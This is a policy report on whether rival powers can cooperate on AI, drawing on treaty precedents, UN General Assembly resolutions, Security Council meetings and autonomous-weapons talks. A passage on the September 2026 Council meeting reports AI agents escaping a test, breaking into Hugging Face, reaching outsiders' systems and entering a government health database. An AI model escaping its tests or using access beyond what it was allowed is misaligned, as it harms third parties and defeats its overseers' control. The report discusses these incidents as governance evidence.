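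The inspectors check countries without nuclear weapons. The treaty never required the superpowers to open their own arsenals, so it required much smaller concessions from them than other proposals of the period. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, contrasts the treaty with Eisenhower's Open Skies plan of 1955, under which each side would have flown over the other's territory. The Soviet Union rejected the plan within weeks.

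In the mid-1960s, American intelligence thought as many as 15 more countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. Since the Nonproliferation Treaty was signed, five have built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Scholars disagree about how much the treaty limited the spread. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, conclude that it made a substantial difference because the superpowers jointly pressured countries that stayed out or cheated, which was feasible because most countries complied willingly. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives more weight to leaders' calculations about their own political survival.

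The safeguards also failed in places. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq tried to make a weapon with uranium that foreign governments had supplied for research. The IAEA later gained wider rights to visit suspect sites at short notice, but only in countries that accept them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty and built weapons, much as a State Department analyst had warned in 1968 that a country might. Even so, both superpowers changed their positions to agree on a specific text, and they kept supporting the inspectors through some of the worst years of the Cold War. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding that arrangement.

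### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention also began as matching American and Soviet drafts in Geneva in August 1971, but it has no inspectors. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, because President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. His advisers saw little military use for germ weapons in a country with nuclear ones, and feared that poorer states could make germ weapons cheaply. Soviet leaders had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped the demand in 1971 as relations with the West improved. The treaty has no inspections, which may also have made it easier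 for them to sign. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the truth only in 1992. According to Slair's article for the history site Not Even Past, a senior official from the programme also disclosed that year that the Soviet Union had developed a highly lethal smallpox strain as a weapon and secretly stored a large amount of it.

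The government that supplied most of the world's smallpox vaccine was also turning the virus into a weapon, so its general attitude to the UN can't explain both actions. Vaccine supply and weapons differed both in whether cheating brought an advantage and in whether others could detect it, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

Weak checking also hurt the side that kept its word. The United States had ended its offensive biological weapons program, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement.

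Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in talks that began in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats while exposing American companies' secrets and defensive research. The objection has some merit, since a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs on the same equipment that makes vaccines. UN inspectors did push Iraq into admitting a biological weapons programme in 1995, but their powers rested on a coalition's military victory over Iraq.

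### Rules for cyber operations

Russia first put information security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998. It wanted a binding treaty, and China wanted firm recognition of each state's control over its own networks. The United States thought existing international law covered most of the issues and preferred voluntary norms for peacetime. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including all three, agreed on 11 such norms. Eight describe steps states should take, such as helping a country under attack or reporting software flaws. Under the other three, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful attacks, intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, or harm its emergency computer response teams.

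Nobody checks compliance. Each government decides for itself whom to blame for an attack, and usually keeps much of its evidence secret.

The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017 because its members disagreed over how international law applies to cyber operations, especially the right of self-defence and a state's right to retaliate against an unlawful act. Cuba argued publicly that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war. In 2018 the Assembly created two parallel processes, an American-backed group of selected experts and a Russian-backed working group open to every member. Both produced consensus reports in 2021 that reaffirmed the 11 norms. A second open working group set up a directory of national contacts for emergencies. In July 2025, more than three years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, its members agreed on a permanent successor, the Global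 Mechanism, which also decides by consensus.

Governments' conduct has been much less encouraging. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017. Russia denies responsibility. In 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained access to power, water and transport systems so that they could disrupt those systems in a crisis. China denies this. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's grid. Such hidden access does no damage until someone uses it, so it may not breach the wording of the norm.

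There might have been more attacks without the norms, and governments do cite them when they accuse one another. But there is no well-documented case of a major power cancelling an operation because of them. The most hopeful comparison is also ambiguous. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported a large fall in Chinese intrusions, but found that it had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise.

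### Two rules for oil tankers

These four cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference caused which result. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist at the University of Oregon, found a cleaner comparison within a single treaty regime, the international rules on oil pollution from ships.

Tankers used to wash out their tanks with seawater and pump the oily mixture overboard. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that an average ship lost about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way. Governments tried to stop this by limiting how much oil a captain could discharge, in the strictest case to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, or under seven tons for that average ship. They also required owners to fit separate ballast tanks, a system for washing tanks with crude oil, or both, depending on the ship's age.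 This equipment greatly reduced the oily waste.

| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost to the owner** | Careful operation could save $17,000 a voyage | Separate tanks cost $5 million a ship, plus $1,500 a voyage |
| **Industry's view** | Mostly supportive | Most shipping states objected |
| **Who could spot a breach** | Air and naval patrols, or inspectors at oil-exporting ports | Inspectors in any port, or during construction |
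| **What could follow** | Prosecution, in some cases only by the ship's home country | Prosecution, or detention of the ship |

In *Regime design matters*, Mitchell (1994) found much higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, even though the limits were cheaper and more popular. Both applied to the same countries over the same years, and owners had strong economic reasons to break both, so Mitchell attributes the gap to the design of the rules. An illegal discharge lasted a few hours on the open sea, but an inspector could see that a tank was missing months or years after the decision not to build it.

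Mitchell's finding supports the algebra of repeated restraint, in which quicker detection makes cheating less attractive. But it comes from merchant shipping, where owners need access to foreign ports and lose money every day a ship is detained. A military programme has no similar vulnerability. The equipment rules, though well designed, also passed only under American pressure, because shipping states wanted to head off a US proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

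### What 224 studies found

A much broader test is less encouraging. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian professor of global health law, published the first synthesis of statistical research on whether treaties work. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, of which 82 reported enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties in six fields. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Some results were the opposite of what the treaties intended. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour.

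Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning sanctions or expulsion for states that break the rules. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies did worse than those from economic organisations, and effects appeared to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, said that agreements among fewer than five or so countries seemed to do best, perhaps because their members already thought alike.

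If these findings hold, they count against a UN role on AI, but the evidence on enforcement is limited. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that two of the five environmental treaties in the analysis had enforcement provisions, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security did. The claim that enforcement helps treaties outside trade therefore rests on two environmental treaties. The studies can't show whether it would help a security treaty, because they include no security treaty with enforcement provisions.

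The method also can't show how much good a treaty did. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the result's distance from zero relative to its uncertainty, so a large study of a small effect can score as high as a small study of a large one. Another limit is that countries choose which treaties to join. If repressive governments sign human rights treaties to win approval, as Poirier and Hoffman suggest, a treaty may look harmful because of who signed it. Scholars have debated this problem for years. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that states willing to comply are more likely to join treaties, but argues that treaties can also constrain their members.

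The result on transparency can be reconciled with Mitchell's findings on tankers if most transparency provisions only require governments to report on themselves, which is very different from letting a foreign inspector board a ship. Smallpox eradication was run through WHO resolutions and budgets rather than a treaty, so a synthesis of treaty studies offers little evidence about joint programmes of that kind.

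### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In the smallpox and nuclear cases, governments owned or tightly licensed most of what mattered. Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a president who promises restraint has to impose it on firms that can sue, lobby or move work abroad. The tanker treaty did reach private owners, but it did so through ports that ships can't avoid. The trade in made-to-order DNA is a closer parallel. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, suppliers in any unregulated country can serve customers whom others would refuse.

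Treaties can also take too long to negotiate. Ireland proposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and the treaty opened for signature ten years later. The basic ingredients of a bomb stayed the same in that time, but AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a rule that names today's technical features could be out of date before it takes effect. The smallpox programme offers a partial solution. When vaccinating everyone proved impractical, its staff were able to switch, without any renegotiation, to finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them.

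Copying may be the hardest problem for an AI agreement. Enriched uranium is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it. A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can make equally good copies. A government could delete a dangerous model in front of witnesses and keep a duplicate elsewhere. This makes AI more like germs and hacking tools, where rivals have had the least success cooperating, than like uranium. However, building a new frontier model still takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than files.

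The politics of AI also differ from those that produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Durable Institution Under Fire* suggests that the treaty may be a product of its time, when two superpowers could settle matters and bring their allies along. Both superpowers had also seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city. American and Chinese leaders have no shared experience of an AI disaster on that scale, and officials in Washington have dismissed the most serious warnings.

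### Candidate conditions for success

Four well-known cases and two studies suggest some conditions worth testing against the AI forums. They can't establish a general law, particularly since people tend to remember dramatic successes and failures.

1. **Each rival wants the result for its own reasons.** The smallpox programme barely existed until the United States did. The reasons can be different, and they can include prestige.

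2. **Outsiders can see whether a party is keeping its promise.** Mitchell's comparison makes this the best-supported condition. It worked for vaccine deliveries and tanker equipment and was missing for germ weapons and hacking.

3. **The rivals settle the core of the text before the wider membership takes it up.** This is how the Non-Proliferation Treaty got through Geneva, and it fits the finding that small negotiations do better. It is clearly not enough, since the Biological Weapons Convention began the same way.

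4. **A standing organisation has the staff and money to do the work.** The WHO had a mandate to eradicate smallpox from 1959, but made real progress only after 1967, when it had a budget and a team. The IAEA already had inspectors when the superpowers needed some.

5. **Someone is able and willing to make a breach costly.** Port states could hold a ship, and the superpowers could lean on their allies. No one can do much to a superpower that cheats, which may be why the nuclear treaty asked so little of them. Smallpox eradication managed without penalties because neither side gained by withholding vaccine, so this condition probably matters only where cheating pays.

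## AI in the General Assembly and the Security Council

The United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and each supported the other's. In 2026, one of the Assembly's committees split over a text proposed by Russia on much the same subject. The Security Council has discussed AI repeatedly since 2023 but has made no decisions about it.

### How a resolution is made

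Diplomats from one or more governments write the first draft of a resolution and take it either to one of the General Assembly's six main committees or straight to the full Assembly, known as the plenary. For large subjects, the Assembly's president may instead appoint two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, to write the draft on behalf of all member states.

Delegations then bargain over the wording in closed meetings with no official record. The sponsor circulates revised drafts and often ends the talks with a silence procedure, under which the latest draft stands unless a delegation objects before a deadline.

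The drafts of the resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue became public, so outsiders could see how negotiators reduced its detail and scope. Talks began in January 2025, with Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators. The second revision, of 4 June, gave fewer details about both bodies than earlier versions, as the digital-rights project CADE noted in *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Three weeks later the co-facilitators explicitly limited the scope to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

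Negotiators retreated furthest on what the Dialogue would produce. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* traces the change across drafts. The third revision mentioned a future Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The fourth replaced this with negotiations on a declaration of "common understandings". In the version the Assembly adopted in August, about two months after the third revision, whatever governments agreed would only feed into further discussions and a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy.

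During the talks, other governments can sign on as co-sponsors. They give up nothing by doing so, but a long list of co-sponsors discourages opponents from demanding a vote. A committee's approval is only a recommendation to the plenary, but the plenary seldom reverses it because every UN member sits on each main committee.

When a draft resolution would add to the UN's costs, the secretariat estimates them before the vote. An African text on international tax cooperation came with such an estimate in late 2024, and 125 countries still voted for it, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. But the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the AI panel and dialogue "within existing resources", as CADE reported. Governments that dislike a new body can accept it more easily on those terms, but the UN, which is already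 shrinking, then has to move staff from other work.

After the General Assembly adopts a resolution, the usual follow-up is a report from the Secretary-General and another debate a year or two later. Nobody has the job of checking whether governments did what the Assembly recommended.

### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States spent about three months negotiating the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), a UN News article republished by Global Issues. The British newspaper Morning Star reported that China was one of the co-sponsors.

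Since the talks were private, the concessions have to be inferred from the final wording. China accepted a good deal of language on human rights, including a call on governments to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights. GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution* highlighted this call as a pledge. A government that uses AI to watch its own population had reason to dislike it, but could accept it because each government judges its own systems.

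The United States accepted a text that was mainly about development and included calls to help poorer countries build their own AI. The text also left out military AI. The United States may not have seen this omission as a concession, since its armed forces had more to lose than most from Assembly recommendations on the subject.

In July China led a resolution on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. The United States co-sponsored it, and it too passed without a vote. China's diplomats had included the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and repeated the commitment to human rights, while American diplomats had accepted a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

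That adjective matters because Chinese officials use it against American limits on chip exports. In December 2024 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). Earlier that month the United States, which had accepted the word in July, had tightened its chip controls on China again. There is also no well-known case of China withdrawing a surveillance system because of the resolution it co-sponsored in March.

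Following up on the July text, China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends, the UN's name for an informal circle of interested governments, to promote AI training. The group was still meeting in May 2026, when China's UN ambassador addressed it (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). That month a Chinese vice-minister also spoke at UN headquarters on AI and engineering skills (*China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*, 2026). In September 2024, the US State Department and eight technology companies promised more than $100 million for AI projects in developing countries, four months before a new administration took over.

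Both efforts may have helped the countries that received them, but they are weaker evidence of cooperation between rivals, because each government was paying for something it already wanted to do. China had advertised its support for developing countries' AI since 2023, and the American programme promoted American companies. The 2024 resolutions clearly pass the first of the four tests for cooperation, since both rivals accepted them. They do badly on the other three. The "refrain from or cease" sentence comes closest to naming an act, but outsiders can't observe most of the systems it covers or tell which of them a government considers unlawful.

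### The vote of November 2026

Russia brought its draft resolution on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee in autumn 2026. Kommersant listed its four co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. China was not among them but voted in favour. Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar also voted yes, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper.

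The committee approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN's press release, which EconoTimes relayed. Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions. The plenary is due to consider the draft in December 2026, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Until the plenary votes, the text remains a committee recommendation.

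Little in the text looks objectionable at first sight. It supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. Its opponents mostly attacked how it would affect other talks. EconoTimes summarised their statements:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had properly discussed the substance. This was probably the review of the Global Digital Compact.
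- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

The British argument is partly circular, because Britain's own vote helped make it true, but the concern is valid. The panel and the dialogue are based on a text that no government blocked in 2025, and a disputed follow-up text could make them seem to belong to one side.

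Russia replied that its draft created no duplicate processes. Chumakov, its deputy representative, told Sputnik that the drafters had deliberately kept politics out and that Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology and aiding development. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful part in making and using AI and in writing the rules for it. This is the strongest argument for the draft because few developing countries had a place in earlier initiatives, though the Global Dialogue had already given them a place.

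Some governments took positions between the two sides. Mexico voted yes but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained, even though China, its partner in the Group of Friends, supported the text. It objected that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue, which suggests that a travel fund might have won over more abstainers than another paragraph about inclusion.

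The American vote is less informative than it looks. That week the United States also opposed a text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran. That text passed by 179 votes to three. The committee decided 12 of its 13 texts by recorded vote. In 2025, only the United States and Argentina voted against the committee's regular resolution on information technology and development, and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations' voting record. The United Kingdom voted for it.

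The change in 2026 was mostly among America's allies, which two years earlier had co-sponsored AI texts led by Washington and Beijing. Russia was more than four years into its full-scale war in Ukraine, so its authorship probably lost the draft some votes, and a similar text from Mexico might have done better. But the procedural complaints would have applied to another sponsor too, and the reported statements aren't enough to separate the two causes.

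### The Security Council's meetings

The United Kingdom held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Between these meetings and afterwards, members hosted informal sessions on subjects such as AI-generated disinformation, using the Arria formula, which lets any member organise a meeting without the Council's agreement. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate in September 2025, where the United States rejected global governance of AI and China called for it.

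None of this produced a Council resolution on AI. At the end of 2025 Slovenia, which was about to leave the Council, issued a joint statement on AI and security with France, Denmark and Greece. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomed the statement, but it represented only four of the Council's fifteen members, of which only France was permanent.

The meeting of 23 September 2026 had a more specific cause. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built by the American company OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Another American company, Anthropic, had reported four cases in which its models reached outsiders' real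 systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

France held the Council's rotating presidency that month and called the meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave his reasons a few weeks later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that the incidents showed models could act outside the limits their designers had set, and that the companies had already promised to secure them better. He doubted that governments had heard about every case.

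France also had to explain why this was the Council's business, since no state had attacked another. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

The legal case for the Security Council treating some AI systems as threats to the peace is fairly strong. The UN Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. An AI system that could help a small group make a pathogen would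 be comparable to either of these threats.

An agent that escapes from a company's test is a harder case. The United States could reasonably call the July break-in a crime between private firms that its own courts and regulators should handle. The Australian intrusion weakens that argument because the target belonged to another government. The Council itself decides what counts as a threat, so persuading the United States and China mattered far more for France than satisfying lawyers.

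Neither the United States nor China accepted a commitment. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. He also told the Security Council that the rapid progress of frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua. China's Fu Cong asked for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described China's position as a call for shared global governance.

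Russia's position does not match either side of this disagreement. Its delegate said that humans must control what AI does, but that each state should decide on those controls for itself. The delegate also said that international dialogue should be among governments and rest on consensus. Russia's view of control is close to the American one. Despite its call for consensus, Russia put its own draft to a vote two months later, and the draft passed over 57 objections.

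In these accounts, none of the three governments named a specific act it would give up. The guests offered narrower ideas. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to check one another's commitments. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for shared reporting of AI incidents.

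Amodei's example would suit the Council unusually well. Resolution 1540 already obliges states to outlaw biological weapons work by private groups, so a new resolution could add duties about AI models. All five permanent members have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so they would not have to give up anything they openly seek. For the same reason, the resolution would do little about a secret state programme. It could still help against terrorists if it required governments to make AI companies test, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

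But an executive can't submit a draft resolution, and no Council member submitted one. The meeting was a briefing and ended without a decision. The guests also didn't represent the whole industry. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported that two Chinese developers would brief the Council. Xinhua's report of the meeting lists only Bengio and the heads of three American companies.

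Slowness, which critics often blame, doesn't explain much in this case. The Stimson Center has complained that many UN procedures date from an era of telegrams, but the Council met about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, with the relevant executives taking part, and it had the facts and the legal power in time. That same month, the United States and China dealt with AI incidents in a bilateral arrangement, where neither had to accept anything about global governance.

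The Secretary-General, António Guterres, made another appeal on 24 November, in a Council debate on conflict and new technology. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of verifying risks, and eventually a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Second Committee approved the Russian draft the same week, and the countries that host most of the leading AI companies were divided over it.

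### Cheap talk or lasting language

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for statements that bind nobody and require the speaker to give up nothing. Such statements can still help governments settle on a common standard. They are much less useful where a government can gain by cheating, because one that plans to cheat will make the same promise as one that doesn't.

Governments can endorse most of what the Assembly has adopted on AI without changing what they do. A government that intends to keep an abusive surveillance system can endorse human rights as easily as one that intends to scrap it. The United States has likewise endorsed Assembly texts on AI while keeping its controls on chip exports. For a decade, governments have also reaffirmed the UN's norms on hacking while their agencies kept hacking.

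Defenders of these texts answer that negotiators usually build on earlier documents. The best precedent is an October 1963 resolution in which the Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. The resolution was not binding, but in 1967 the same prohibition became part of the Outer Space Treaty, which binds both Russia and the United States.

Wording on AI has already begun to pass from one resolution to another in this way. The preamble of the 2025 draft on the panel and dialogue, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), recalls several earlier resolutions. One of them contained the Global Digital Compact, in which governments made a non-binding promise to create both bodies. The Assembly set them up within a year. The limit to non-military AI also passed from text to text and became part of the panel's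 mandate, so its 40 scientists may study only non-military uses. This limit restricts the UN but not the governments competing over AI.

In March 2024 the United States won agreement to a sentence saying that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life of an AI system. The Russian draft of 2026, as quoted by Kommersant, has nearly the same sentence. Belarus and North Korea co-sponsored that draft, and the United States voted against it. Wording can evidently stay in use after the government that proposed it has lost interest in it. It can also lose much of its meaning if governments with no intention of acting on it find it convenient.

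The European objection in November gives the second reading some indirect support, because diplomats would have little reason to worry about a text influencing a later process if they thought nobody would read it again. But they might also have been defending their own standing in that process, which would be posturing too. Neither motive requires anyone to train or use AI differently.

The 1963 resolution stood out because it came after the American and Soviet governments had told each other, and the world, that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The Assembly put this understanding into a public text that lawyers could later copy into a treaty. On AI, the nearest equivalent would be for the United States and China to agree on a specific limit between themselves and then bring it to the UN. The two countries agreed on the wording of the July 2024 resolution, but that resolution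 was not based on any such limit.

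## Autonomous weapons talks under the consensus rule

Since 2013, governments have been meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether to limit weapons that select and attack targets without a person's intervention. This subject is much more specific than those of the General Assembly's AI resolutions. The United States, China and Russia all take part, and the CCW's consensus rule lets any of them stop the talks. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years writing a text, but they did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

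### How the convention works

The CCW dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each on one type of weapon. Its parties meet every year and hold a longer review conference about every five years. To study a difficult subject, they set up a group of governmental experts, which any party may attend, and give it a mandate and a set number of meeting days. The group reports back, and the parties decide what to do next. Every step needs consensus, including adopting the agenda.

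The consensus rule has not always led to deadlock. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had come to rely on them. The Pentagon cancelled a laser weapon that autumn, China reportedly stopped making one it had offered for sale, and the United States, China and Russia all eventually joined the protocol. But the ban was very narrow. It did not cover range-finding and guidance lasers, and armies could manage without the blinding kind.

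The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold covers the talks in the newsletter of Lex International, which favours a treaty.

### From expert meetings to draft elements

The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then created a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. These confirmed that international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight, applies to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles did not define the weapons or ban any.

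The mandate then advanced through small changes in wording. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to UNODA (2022), the UN's disarmament office. The 2023 mandate, reproduced by UNODA (2025), asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words let some governments work towards a treaty and others towards guidelines. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the mandate a "carefully crafted formula" when explaining it to a separate UN consultation, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

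The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a single draft that In den Bosch kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A drone would count if a soldier sent it into an area and it found and attacked a tank by itself, but not if a pilot steered it onto the tank.

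On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final elements by consensus. In den Bosch presented them the next week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe the weapons, require human judgment and control, list ways to reduce risk, and deal with accountability.

*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States and Russia had asked for late changes and deletions. The United States formally asked at least six countries for support. Austria later complained that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the loss of passages on ethics and on how to exercise human control in practice. France wanted more work on legal reviews of modified weapons, and on how far a system may change the limits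 of its own mission.

American diplomats praised the report, particularly the passages on human judgment. These were probably easy for them to accept, since a Pentagon directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. Russia also welcomed the report, but said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

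### What consensus does to a text

Suppose that each of the CCW's 128 parties would accept a given text with a probability of 0.99, and that each decides independently. The probability that all of them accept is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28.

So a text that each government is almost certain to accept would still fail nearly three times in four. For the text to have an even chance of adoption, each government would have to accept it with a probability of about 0.995.

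The calculation exaggerates the danger that the number of parties alone poses to agreement, because governments do not decide independently. The 27 members of the European Union coordinate, allies consult one another, and dozens of countries with no plans to build autonomous weapons have little reason to object. If all 128 parties always decided alike, the same text would pass 99% of the time.

One determined state is a much bigger obstacle. The chance that everyone accepts a text cannot be higher than the chance that the most reluctant party does. If 127 parties are certain to accept and the last has a 5% chance of accepting, the text has a 5% chance of success. Removing 100 of the willing parties would not change that, but raising the holdout's chance to 50% would make success ten times as likely.

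Negotiators therefore tend to weaken the text until the most reluctant government stops objecting. Governments that want strong rules can also veto a draft, but this gives them less leverage, because blocking a weak text leaves them with no rules at all, while a government content with no agreement can wait.

The consensus rule also makes it hard to tell how many governments oppose a text. If Russia is going to object anyway, another government that dislikes the text can keep quiet and avoid the blame.

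### Plans for the November conference

Governments brought very different plans to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026) describes the most ambitious plan in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The Straits Times (2026) reports the American plan in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

| | Intended result | Time allowed |
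|---|---|---|
| **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** | Draft of a binding protocol | 25 days of talks, all in 2027 |
| **Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject** | Draft of a binding protocol | 30 days of talks in 2027 and 2028 |
| **United States** | Non-binding agreement | Five years |
| **What the conference decided** | "An instrument" of undecided legal force | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |

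Britain, France and Germany proposed a compromise: negotiations that would leave open whether the result was binding.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law already covers any weapon. Under that law, an army may not use a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a computer aims it. Russia adds that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. The Red Cross and most of the parties reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. A commander is supposed to judge whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians, and it is hard to see how one could do this for a drone that picks its target hours later.

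Both arguments depend partly on how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong target, and there is little public evidence on that. The two camps are closer on content than their arguments suggest. In September the United States itself proposed more work on how existing rules apply to these weapons and what governments should do to comply. The camps mainly disagree about whether the answers should be binding.

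China's position is harder to classify. In September its delegate supported "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. China has also said for years that it favours a ban, but only on an unusually narrow class of weapons. Breaking Defense, an American trade publication, explained in 2023 that the ban would cover only systems that "do not have any human oversight and cannot be terminated" once released. Chinese working papers add further conditions, including that the weapon can learn and expand its abilities in ways people did not expect.

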